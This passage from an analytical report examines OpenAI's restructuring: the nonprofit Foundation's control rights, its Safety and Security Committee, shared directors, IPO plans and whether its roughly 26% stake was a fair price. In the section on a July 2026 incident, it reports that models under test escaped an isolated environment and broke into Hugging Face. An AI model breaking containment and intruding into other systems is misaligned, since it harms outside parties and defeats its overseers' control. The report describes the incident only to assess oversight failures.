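However, the shorter mission in the new tax wording had been in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation since 2020. As quoted by 80,000 Hours, the certificate mentions safety only in a separate sentence, which says the nonprofit may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology". The MOU left the certificate's mission unchanged.

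Ebrahim's concern about accountability is also weaker than it looks, because the mission-only rule explicitly includes safety and security. The attorneys general can enforce that commitment, whereas a description in a tax return creates no comparable duty. The change in wording may still reflect how OpenAI wants to present itself, but it is poor evidence that the restructuring weakened the nonprofit's legal duties.

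### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release. The MOU also required the company to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the recapitalization. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the same information as the company's directors. In November 2025 the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired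 general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. All three were also directors of the company.

Under the memorandum of understanding (MOU), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release even if the model passes the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. If the SSC objected, management would have to satisfy it, perhaps by adding safeguards or running more tests.

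Management could instead appeal to the company's board. Management could argue that a delay would hold up medical research, which concerns the mission, but not that the delay would cost OpenAI revenue. Even if the directors agreed with management, the contract would require the SSC's approval. The Foundation could enforce the contract in court or replace the directors. Investors could vote an SSC member off the company's board, but the member would keep their seats on the Foundation's board and the committee.

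The Foundation's board would be the greater threat to the SSC's decision. Under the MOU, the committee keeps its power to halt releases, but the MOU also allows for changes to the committee's authority and requires only advance notice of material ones. Apart from the rules about the chair, it doesn't specify who sits on the committee. A board that disagreed with the SSC could therefore appoint new members if it could defend this as serving the mission.

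Management might also claim that the objection isn't about safety, for example if the committee feared the model would put many people out of work. Neither the MOU nor, according to Aguilar and Bracy, the company's certificate defines "safety and security". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that there was at least an argument for letting the SSC decide what falls within its remit. The MOU gives this some support, because it applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" SSC members take in that role. But it ties the approval right to OpenAI's earlier practice and refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's powers. OpenAI had not published that resolution by September 2026, so outsiders can't tell how far the veto extends.

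Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September report on OpenAI's compliance, welcomed this testimony but noted that he gave no dates or reasons. Some of the delays may therefore predate the recapitalization. The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release when management cooperates, but not what would happen if management resisted.

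### Shared directors and part-time oversight

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it had arranged this to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Sharing directors lets the Foundation's board learn of the company's plans early and makes management less likely to receive conflicting instructions from two boards.

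The Foundation's main sanction is to dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people who could use it are company directors themselves and would be judging their own conduct. Transformer reported that these shared directors largely deferred to Altman. Not For Private Gain argued that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if they were loyal mainly to the company. The MOU requires shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

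OpenAI added David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the bank BNY, as shared directors in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By then, six of the Foundation's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora is also a major customer. The MOU requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

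The best evidence that the Foundation is becoming more independent came on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of model evaluations and all work on OpenAI.

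The appointment met the MOU's requirement that, within a year, a second director in addition to the SSC chair serve only on the Foundation's board. It came about seven weeks before the deadline, though the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded the company in October 2026, called it a last-minute step that satisfied the minimum. It also brought in the kind of safety expertise that critics had requested in November 2025. But OpenAI had originally said that one of the directors on both boards would leave the company's board. It added an eleventh director to the Foundation's board instead, so nine directors remained on both.

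Christiano adds expertise, but the SSC is still short of time because its members serve part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees. The September report, which came out before Christiano's appointment, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive. Asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research rather than oversight, but the answer is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's duty to oversee safety.

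The MOU does not require the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card* says it does. The MOU requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand help for the SSC without the company's consent, so any lack of staff is largely the Foundation's own choice.

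### The Hugging Face incident and California's investigation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to reporting cited by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but advised that the tests did not need to stop.

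OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, or whether the committee had approved the tests. A veto over releases would not have helped, because the models were still under development. The SSC also has authority over development practices, but it can use it only if it knows what is happening.

The September report rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The public evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that OpenAI failed to contain its models and missed warnings. It does not show that directors considered investors' interests when making safety decisions. The directors may never have considered the risky tests, which would point to a failure of oversight instead.

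California's attorney general was already investigating OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy wrote on 22 July that the office had confirmed this in reply to a public records request, but they did not describe the investigation's scope. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a Politico report from September, says that the office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. Such an inquiry could establish what the SSC knew, including facts that OpenAI has not published.

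### Control after a stock market listing

On the day OpenAI announced its new structure, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering, or IPO). In August its finance chief told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

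Nothing in the MOU ends the Foundation's control when the company goes public. The Class N shares would remain in force, and OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to issue any new shares that weakened them. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive an IPO, and to publish any approvals the Foundation gave for it. Aguilar and Bracy urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to pause the IPO or set conditions on it until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks. They argued that investors needed to know that the company would be controlled by a charity with a duty to put its mission ahead of the share price.

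A listing could put more pressure on the SSC, since halting a major release might immediately lower the share price. It would also make it easier for investors to defend the mission, by cutting the stake that plaintiffs need to enforce a PBC's balancing duty from billions of dollars' worth of shares to $2 million. Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule improves stockholders' chances if they sue the company for neglecting safety for profit.

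## How much of OpenAI the nonprofit owns, and whether the share is fair

The Foundation's Class N shares give it control of OpenAI Group no matter how few ordinary shares it owns. Its ordinary shares determine how much money it has for charitable work. In October 2025 it received about 26% of the company in place of its old right to everything above the investors' profit caps. The exchange favors the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably favors the other shareholders if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable.

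### The division of shares and the warrant

The recapitalization valued OpenAI Group at about $500 billion. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the remaining 47% went to other investors and to current and former employees. All these shareholders own the same kind of stock, so they gain from any rise in its price in proportion to their holdings.

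The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in late 2040. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it gets. If the rise is measured from the price at closing, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the Foundation to get any. It would have to be worth even more if it had issued new shares in the meantime, because new investors' money adds to a company's value without raising the price of each share.

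OpenAI's description of the warrant omits the milestone price, the number of shares and the formula that connects them. It also leaves unclear whether the Foundation would have to pay for the shares. OpenAI says a warrant is generally a right to buy shares at a set price, but it uses the same phrase for this warrant's milestone.

The best public clue to the warrant's value is the nonprofit's 2025 tax return, which The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times's report. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. If those rights are the warrant, as seems likely, it was worth almost a fifth as much as the ordinary stake, or about five more percentage points of the company. The $26.8 billion is an estimate of the present value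 of a distant and uncertain payment, and it could prove far too high or too low.

### What Microsoft received and gave up

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, Fortune (2025) reported, and their partnership agreement restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's stake was 27%. It would have been 32.5% without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

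Microsoft's most valuable gain may have been access to AGI. The old contract gave it no rights to AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI.

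In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, along with any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download, and serve US national security customers on any cloud. Azure was to remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, until AGI. Fortune's summary of the change as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights is therefore too broad.

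Microsoft's access to AGI came partly out of the nonprofit's old right to it. That right was separate from the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps, so comparing percentages leaves out the loss.

### The old claim compared with the new one

As a simplified example, suppose OpenAI eventually distributes a total value of X to all its owners, and investors and employees could have taken at most C before reaching their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received the remainder, X − C, or nothing if X was smaller than C. It now receives 0.26X.

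The old claim is worth more when X − C > 0.26X, which simplifies to X > C/0.74. OpenAI has not published its combined caps, so the table uses a hypothetical C of $1 trillion, which puts the crossover at about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value distributed (X) | Old claim (X − C) | New claim (0.26X) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |

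Above $1 trillion, every additional dollar would once have gone to the nonprofit. Now it gets 26 cents.

Nobody knew in October 2025 what X would be, so whether the exchange was fair also depends on how likely each outcome was. Suppose OpenAI was certain to distribute either $1 trillion or $2 trillion, and the chance of the larger amount was p. The old claim would be worth p × $1 trillion on average, and the new one $260 billion plus p × $260 billion. The two are equal when p is about 35%. Someone who thought the chance was higher should have preferred the old claim, if they were indifferent to risk and delay.

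The example leaves out several things:

- **The warrant.** It would add to the new claim, but only if the share price rises more than tenfold.
- **Dilution.** New shares reduce the Foundation's 26%. Under the old structure, new investors would have brought caps of their own, which would have raised C.
- **Timing.** The nonprofit stood last in line for profits and might have waited decades. It can sell ordinary shares much sooner.
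- **The nonprofit's other interest.** The nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own, so it might have received something even when X was below C.
- **Rising caps.** If the investors' contracts raised their caps over time, C would have grown and the old claim would have shrunk.

Some of these favor the old claim and others the new one. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

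### The dispute over the price

Critics object that the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became hugely successful. The caps mattered most in that case, since a company that built AGI might earn far more than investors needed as an incentive. If X were $5 trillion in the example, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth $4 trillion and its new one $1.3 trillion. To close the gap, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share to 80%, but OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity".

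One answer is that X is not fixed. OpenAI argued throughout that ordinary shares would help it raise capital, and a smaller share of a more valuable company can be worth more. But the company would have to become much more valuable. In the example, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion under the old structure if OpenAI distributed $2 trillion. With a 26% stake, it would receive that much only if OpenAI distributed about $3.85 trillion.

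OpenAI also points out that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. That is some evidence of a careful process. It does little to show whether the price was fair, because neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general published a valuation, and most of the board's members were also directors of the company on the other side of the exchange.

A better argument is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It needed one, since it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to its tax return. Money for making society more resilient to AI is most useful before the most dangerous systems exist, and a claim that pays only after investors have made large profits might pay too late. This justifies giving up some of the eventual total for earlier money,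 but it doesn't show how much the nonprofit should have given up.

Critics add that control is itself worth money, since buyers usually pay extra for a controlling stake in a company. This objection is weaker against the final deal than against the December 2024 plan, because the Foundation is not owed compensation for a power it kept. But choosing the directors is a weaker power than managing the business directly. The difference was probably worth something to investors, and OpenAI has not explained whether the 26% stake includes compensation for it.

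Based on the public evidence, the price could be fair or much too low. OpenAI could narrow that range considerably by publishing the total of the old profit caps, the warrant's terms and the advisers' valuation.

### Musk's bid as a measure of value

On 10 February 2025, eight months before OpenAI's restructuring closed, Musk, xAI and a group of investment firms announced an offer for the nonprofit's assets. They offered $97.375 billion in a letter of intent and expected to pay entirely in cash, Mathews reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI* (2025). The offer would expire on 10 May unless OpenAI accepted or refused it earlier. The buyers wanted access to OpenAI's financial records and staff first, and the final price was open to negotiation.

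The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. It called the bid "not in the best interests" of OpenAI's mission, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. Musk had given more details of the proposal in a court filing. William Savitt, a lawyer for the board, replied that the filing added new conditions and showed the offer was "in fact not a bid at all", Spectrum News 13 (2025) reported.

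The California petitioners had treated the bid as a minimum value for the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit did well by that standard, because its stake at closing was worth about a third more than the bid and it kept control. But OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in spring 2025 to about $500 billion in October, so a fair price in February would have been out of date by the time of the exchange.

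The bid is also a poor guide because Musk could have gained from taking over a competitor to xAI, or just from making it more expensive for OpenAI to buy out the nonprofit. His price also covered control, which the Foundation did not sell in October. The buyers had not yet examined OpenAI's books and might have lowered their offer after doing so. The bid makes it hard to argue that the nonprofit's interests were worth only a few billion dollars, but it can't show whether 26% was enough.

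### The stake and the spending since the deal

Later funding rounds have made the Foundation's stake more valuable while reducing its percentage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the stake at over $180 billion. The funding round then under way closed at the end of March, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

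OpenAI gave no new percentage when it announced the $180 billion figure, and Aguilar and Bracy were still using 26% in July. The nonprofit's current share is almost certainly lower. The spring round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, which would reduce a 26% stake to about 22%. The November round was too small to change the percentage much. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion.

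That estimate could be off by tens of billions of dollars. New shares for employees would lower it, and so would a sale by the Foundation. The Decoder (2026) reported that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars' worth of shares in the spring round so that OpenAI could issue fewer new ones. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued shares for that money, the Foundation's current percentage is slightly higher than estimated.

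The Foundation has spent very little of this wealth so far. When the deal closed, it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Taylor's announcement gave no deadline. The Foundation's 2025 grants totaled about $41 million. Almost all of that was a $40.5 million award to 208 nonprofits for work such as job training, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Most of this work falls outside the two areas covered by the $25 billion commitment.

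Spending rose in 2026. In March the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to Fortune (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026). Even if all of those grants count toward the $25 billion, the Foundation has approved about 4% of the commitment and paid out less. A new charity needs time to hire staff and find good projects, but OpenAI defended the exchange partly by arguing that the nonprofit would have money before AGI, and that advantage shrinks the longer the money goes unspent.

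US tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. On a stake of $140 billion, that would be $7 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which still qualifies as a public charity despite its name, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that much of the Foundation's wealth also exists only on paper. The Foundation will probably have to sell shares to spend $25 billion, and selling would be easier after the stock market listing that OpenAI is preparing. But it would give up any future gains on the shares it sold, so it has a financial reason to delay spending whenever its directors expect OpenAI's share price to keep rising.
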